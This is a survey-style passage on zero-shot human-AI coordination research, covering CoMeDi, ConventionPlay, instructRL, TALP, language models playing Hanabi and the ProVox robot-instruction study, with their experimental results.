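The argument is weaker for Coordination Ring, where CoMeDi had its largest lead. The extra starting states raised the average cross-play score from 96 to 198, but the self-play score also rose, from 214 to 269. The remaining gap of 71 points is worth more than three soups. Incompatible conventions, such as moving around the ring in opposite directions, may explain some of it.

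Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their new version hides the recipe from some players. In one kitchen, a cook who cannot see the recipe has to work out what the partner's signals mean from whether deliveries succeed. Other-play agents averaged 175 points with themselves and −11 in cross-play. Agents trained with varied partners, using Strouse and colleagues' method, averaged 95 and 23. The experiments did not include CoMeDi.

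### Later tests of CoMeDi's conventions

An independent study, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found a case where CoMeDi missed an important convention. Eighty people played with nine agents in two complex kitchens. In one, cooks could make onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient could ruin the pot. CoMeDi never learned to use tomatoes and did poorly with people there, although participants in the other kitchen rated its coordination highly.

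Liang and colleagues attribute this to the unrecoverable state that results when one cook makes onion soup and the other makes tomato soup. This would be a particular problem for CoMeDi because mixed-play combines moves from both conventions and then requires the new one to score from the resulting state, which is hard if the pot is already ruined. The penalty meant to stop sabotage can therefore discourage a convention that is genuinely incompatible.

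Agents can also score badly with new partners because they sabotage them, rather than because their conventions differ. In Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, CoMeDi's policies for Cramped Room scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play because the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop their partners from finishing any soup. The paper's own method scored 240 in both tests, so Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little genuine variety in conventions.

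Their method requires every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Each agent learns only to maximize its score with a special training partner, so it is never rewarded for ruining a game. The training partner learns to steer the agent towards policies that clash with those of the other agents.

This is consistent with CoMeDi's high scores with people in the same kitchen, because the agent they played with had imitated only self-play games, where blocking a partner served no purpose. But if the training conventions behaved like the ones Lauffer and colleagues found, they were less varied than their cross-play scores suggested.

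Mixed-play may still produce useful training partners. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) compared their method, ROTATE, with existing ones on five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game, using simulated partners that the agents had not encountered. CoMeDi was the best of the existing methods, a result they attribute to mixed-play. ROTATE repeatedly creates partners that expose the agent's current weaknesses. It trains each partner to widen the gap between the best score anyone could get with that partner and the score the agent gets, while rewarding the partner for staying competent in the states that arise during training. ROTATE had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but CoMeDi performed similarly in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination.

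### Partners who adapt too

Each of CoMeDi's training conventions is fixed. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that agents trained with partners that use fixed conventions learn to follow the partner's convention, even when the partner could have switched to a better one. In an earlier version, they compare the problem to two strangers who speak several languages, some of them in common, and who may try a few before settling on the one that works best.

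ConventionPlay first groups self-play policies into conventions by their cross-play scores. It then trains adaptive partners that can each follow several but not all conventions. The final agent trains with both fixed and adaptive partners, so it has to find out what each one can do.

In one test, two players have 20 rounds to try to choose the same action from a set of eight, each with a different value. When the partner always chose the least valuable action, most other methods matched it within one to three rounds. ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six rounds before matching it. This made its score slightly lower than those of the best methods with fixed partners, but it scored higher with adaptive ones.

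The better version of ConventionPlay reached 52.6% of the maximum score with adaptive partners in this game, and CoMeDi reached 48.1%. In a manufacturing game where two agents must choose one of five ways to build an object, ConventionPlay reached 53.7% and CoMeDi 8.9%. Agents trained by other methods often got stuck in the manufacturing game, each waiting for the other to commit. The comparison favours ConventionPlay somewhat, because it started from 40 policies in the first game and 30 in the second, while CoMeDi had 20 and 10.

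Sriraman and colleagues also tried an agent with memory, trained by reinforcement learning to play with CoMeDi's conventions instead of imitating them. With fixed partners and equally valuable conventions, its score rose from 66% to 80% in a game about meeting at a landmark but fell from 63% to 38% in the manufacturing game. Memory alone may therefore not fix CoMeDi's difficulty sticking to a convention.

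In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize training with varied but fixed partners. They first train simulated humans to adapt to a set of fixed robots, then train a robot to work with those simulated humans. The simulated humans learn to wait until their partner's choice is clear, and the robot learns to commit first.

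In a version of Overcooked that requires cooperation, this robot succeeded in 90% of short tests with eight unfamiliar adaptive partners. The next-best agent succeeded in 57.5%, and the Stanford method from 2020 that summarizes a partner's strategy as a list of numbers averaged 45%. The comparison did not include CoMeDi. The partners were all simulated, as in the ConventionPlay experiments. Biswas and colleagues plan to run user studies.

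## Telling the agent in words which convention to learn

People often settle on a convention by talking about it first. Hu and Sadigh (2023) applied this idea to training agents in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*. In their method, instructRL, a person writes an instruction and the agent learns to play well while following it. They offer instructRL as an alternative to training with many varied partners, which takes more computing and helps only if the partners' conventions include the ones people prefer.

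### One natural solution among many

Hu and Sadigh first tested the method on a game called Say-Select. Two players, Alice and Bob, have five numbered balls in front of them, some worth 1 point and the others −1. Only Alice can see the values. On each turn she says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes goes back on the table with a value of −1.

The pair can play perfectly with any code that gives each ball its own number. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such codes, and they all earn the same reward. The obvious one to a person is that Bob takes the ball Alice names and quits when she repeats a number, because that ball is now worth −1.

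Both players used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future score for each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. Without an instruction, they ended up with arbitrary codes that varied from run to run. When Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten runs reached the natural solution. Alice had no instruction, but once Bob tended to take the ball she named, she scored higher by naming the right one.

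A small language model turned the instruction into probabilities for Bob's actions. Its input included only Alice's latest number, which was not enough to determine when Bob should quit, so Bob learned that from the reward.

### From an instruction to a prior policy

Experienced Hanabi players often use one kind of hint, colour or rank, to mark cards to play and the other to mark cards to keep. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each version. The colour instruction tells the agent to play the cards that a colour hint points to, and to consider giving a colour hint after any other move by its partner. The rank instruction is the same, with "rank" in place of "colour".

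A simple program describes the partner's last move in a sentence. For each action the agent could take, it sends GPT-3.5 a yes/no question, such as whether the agent should play the card at position A. The action's mark, L, is 1 if "yes" is the more probable answer and 0 otherwise. The language model doesn't receive the rules or the rest of the game. There are only 3,852 questions for each instruction, so the researchers collected all the answers before training.

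The marks give a prior policy, a rough policy towards which training pulls the agent:

p(a) = exp(βL(a)) / Σ_b exp(βL(b)),

with β set to 1 for Q-learning. If two of ten legal actions have a mark of 1, each of those gets a probability of 0.20 and each of the others 0.07. This would be a terrible way to play Hanabi, but it only has to indicate a direction.

Q-learning then updates its estimate Q for an action a, taken after a history of observations and actions τ:

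Q(τ, a) ← r + γ Q(τ′, a′), where a′ is the action b that maximizes Q(τ′, b) + λ log p(b).

Here r is the reward, τ′ is the history one step later, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The weight λ sets how strongly the extra term affects the agent's choice of action, but the agent does not count this term as reward. For PPO, another standard learning algorithm, Hu and Sadigh instead add a penalty for moving away from the prior policy.

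### A small push from a neutral start

When β is 1, log p is 1 higher for an action marked 1 than for an action marked 0, so the action marked 1 has an advantage of λ. This starts at 0.15 points, while playing a card successfully scores 1 point. λ halves every 50,000 updates over the 250,000 updates of training, so the advantage is about 0.009 points by the last stage.

Suppose the agent expects 18.0 points after an action that fits the instruction and 18.1 after one that does not. At first, the language model's bonus raises the 18.0 to 18.15, so the agent follows the instruction. If the other action were worth 18.2, the agent would ignore the instruction. The language model therefore mostly affects the choice between actions of nearly equal value. Once both players follow the instruction, following it can become the best response even without the bonus.

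Hu and Sadigh started their Hanabi agents from the level-1 agent of off-belief learning rather than training them from scratch. That agent interprets hints literally, plays a card only when the card is certain to be safe, and gives a fair mixture of colour and rank hints. Starting from it reduced the computing needed and made separate runs converge on the same policy. It also means that the Hanabi experiments tested whether an instruction can make an agent favour one of two kinds of hint it already uses, which is easier than creating a convention from nothing.

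### The colour and rank agents

The instructions barely reduced scores in self-play. Over three runs each, the Q-learning agents averaged 23.78 points with the colour instruction, 23.92 with the rank instruction and 23.96 without an instruction. The PPO agents averaged between 24.10 and 24.25. The instructed agents relied heavily on the type of hint named in their instruction, while the uninstructed Q-learning agent used both types to mark playable cards.

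In Hanabi, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as a hand-written rule on every question. A few lines of code could therefore have produced the same prior policy, so the language model was more a convenience than a source of knowledge about the game.

The method also works when some of the language model's answers are wrong. With a shorter, less carefully worded instruction, GPT-3.5 gave about 110 wrong answers out of 3,852. Most of the errors under the colour instruction came after a rank hint, for example when the model approved playing a card that it should have left alone. Agents trained on these answers still averaged 23.75 (colour) and 23.71 (rank) with the original agents, compared with 23.80 and 23.77 for original agents from different runs. Randomly reversing 10–15% of the correct answers had no noticeable effect either.

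### Ten people, with and without the instruction

Ten people each played three games in random order: one with the plain Q-learning agent, one with either the colour or the rank agent without seeing its instruction, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. A team that lost all three lives scored 0, so the last column is the total points divided by the number of finished games.

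| Agent | Average score | Games lost | Average of finished games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 9.80 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Showing people the instruction raised the average score by 10.9 points. If lost games had fallen from six to one but finished games had still averaged 19.5, the overall average would have risen by 9.75. Almost nine tenths of the gain therefore came from avoiding fatal mistakes, and the rest from playing better in finished games.

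The sample is small. If the games are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06 for the difference between six losses and one.

Hu and Sadigh conclude that people coordinate much better with an agent when they know the instruction it trained on. But participants were not given a description of the plain agent's strategy. Telling them that both kinds of hint usually mean "play" might have helped just as much. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of knowing a partner's strategy from any benefit of training the partner on an instruction. People who had not seen the instruction scored no better with the instruction-trained agent than with the plain one, so the training did not help by itself. The advantage of training on an instruction may be that it provides a short, accurate description of the strategy from the start, whereas someone would have to work out the plain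 agent's strategy by watching it play.

The researchers wrote the instructions, and the participants read one and adapted to it. The study therefore tested telling people the agent's convention rather than telling the agent theirs.

A high cross-play score between machines did not predict success with people, as was also true of the self-play bot in the other-play study. The plain agent averaged 23.77 when paired with agents from other runs of the same method, about the same as the instructed agents.

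### Adding words after training

An instructRL agent must be retrained to follow a different instruction. Hu and Sadigh tried to avoid this by adding λ log p to the trained plain agent's estimates during play. Its average score rose from 21.86 to 22.04 at best with the colour agent as partner, and from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank agent. Its self-play score fell steadily as λ increased. A likely reason is that the agent's estimates still assumed a partner who followed the old convention, and the bonus did not correct that assumption.

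Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment*, do more of the work beforehand. Their method, TALP, deals with teammates who have different personal goals, which is a broader problem than choosing between equally good conventions. For each goal on a fixed list, they train a varied group of teammates, a network that predicts how such teammates move, and a policy for helping them. When a new teammate describes its goal, a language model compares the description with each goal on the list and turns the similarities into probabilities. The agent then updates these as it watches the teammate:

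P(goal | moves) ∝ P(moves | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose a teammate could be heading for any of four corners and says only "go to the bottom". The language model might give each bottom corner a probability of 0.45 and each top corner 0.05. The teammate then steps left, a move with probability 0.8 if its goal is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. This raises the probability of the bottom-left corner to 0.72. The agent uses a general policy that works with any goal until it is confident enough, then switches to the policy for the most likely goal.

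In Overcooked, TALP averaged 43.9 points without a description, 45.4 with a vague one and 49.2 with a precise one. No other method exceeded 39.3 in any of these conditions, so about half of TALP's lead with a precise description came from the description and the rest from other parts of the method. The teammates were all simulated, and TALP can only recognize goals on its list.

### Language models as players

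A large language model can take a new instruction from its prompt without retraining. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this in Hanabi. The researchers built artificial stand-ins for people from 101,096 two-player games on a website whose players follow a published set of strategies, the H-group conventions. They trained networks to imitate these players, then improved the networks through self-play, using regularization to keep them close to the imitations. The two-player stand-ins chose the same move as the person 63% of the time in games left out of their training. The researchers have not yet tested the stand-ins with live players.

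The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points with these stand-ins, and 9.91 when its prompt described the H-group conventions. The median was 0 in both cases, so the team lost at least half its games even with the description. In three-player games, the description made almost no difference (14.38 without it, 14.62 with it). These figures come from only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

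The best two-player agent, a level-4 agent from off-belief learning, was trained without human games or a description of the conventions and averaged 21.04. An agent can therefore fit human conventions well without being told about them. Strouse and colleagues' method of training on varied partners averaged 14.01. The challenge did not include instructRL.

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 averaged a much higher 14.2 in two-player games, but it played with a copy of itself and kept its points after losing all its lives. The best of the 17 language models tested averaged about 15 to 18 points under the same scoring rule. The group included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

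Ramesh and colleagues also paired different models and found that the pairs' scores fell between the two models' self-play scores. This suggests that the language models relied less on private codes than agents trained by self-play do, at least in Hanabi.

Newer models still invent such codes in simpler games. In the game where one player can signal "cat" or "dog" with a light, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to show its partner the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. If half of all partners read the light one way and half the other, signalling earns 0 points on average. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 chose to show the animal about 75% of the time. When they added to the prompt that its partner was an identical copy, this fell to about 5%, but the copies did not reliably agree on a code.

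The researchers then gave every model the same short text advising against any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The models now consistently chose the safe option in the cat-and-dog game. The text reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But in games where partners could have formed a convention as they played, the models kept taking the safe option and never formed one.

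An instruction like Hu and Sadigh's tells both players to use the same convention. This could prevent some of the failures the models had in a small version of Hanabi. One player treated every hinted card as a card to play, but its partner did not give hints for that purpose.

### Rules from the agent, and words before a task

The Stanford group has since tried having the agent write its own instruction. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026), a language model compares the agent's best and worst games and writes a rule that explains the difference. The agent then trains on this rule using instructRL's formula, and the cycle repeats. In Say-Select, the rules came to describe the natural solution, and the players reached it without an instruction from a human.

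The language model's own bias toward matching numbers may explain part of this. When Srivastava and colleagues swapped the good and bad examples, the resulting rules slowed learning, but Bob's policy still ended up closer to the natural one than it did with plain Q-learning.

They also tested what happens when an instruction is wrong for the partner. They had Alice follow a fixed random code, such as saying 1 for ball 3. With the instruction to match her number, instructRL learned her code more slowly than plain Q-learning. The agent that wrote its own rules learned the code faster than instructRL because it could revise its rules.

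In three studies, people used the rules from this method or descriptions based on them. In the largest, 50 students each had to find their way through a maze. Some first read a rule that an agent had learned in a similar maze, such as going south from red squares. These students needed fewer steps than those who saw a map of the agent's best moves or had no help. The study shows that the rules were useful to people, but it did not test coordination because the students worked alone.

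In *ProVox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) had users give their own instructions before working with a robot arm. The user types a goal and can teach the robot named actions. For example, "pack" might mean picking up an object, moving it to the lunch bag and letting go. A language model then uses the goal and these actions to suggest what the robot should do next, and the robot waits for the user to agree.

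In a test with 26 people, each person described a task they had seen on video. The model suggested an average of 8.96 correct actions when it had both the person's goal and their named actions, 3.88 with only the goal, 2.76 with only the actions and 0.44 with neither. Five people taught an action called "pack" and between them gave it three different meanings, so a robot with one fixed meaning for the word would have misunderstood some of them.

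Nine people then packed three lunch bags with the robot. They took 11.63 minutes on average, 39% less than the 18.98 minutes with an earlier system that waited for commands. Including the 5.58 minutes of typing and teaching beforehand, the new system took about 9% less time, although the set-up would matter less in a longer task.
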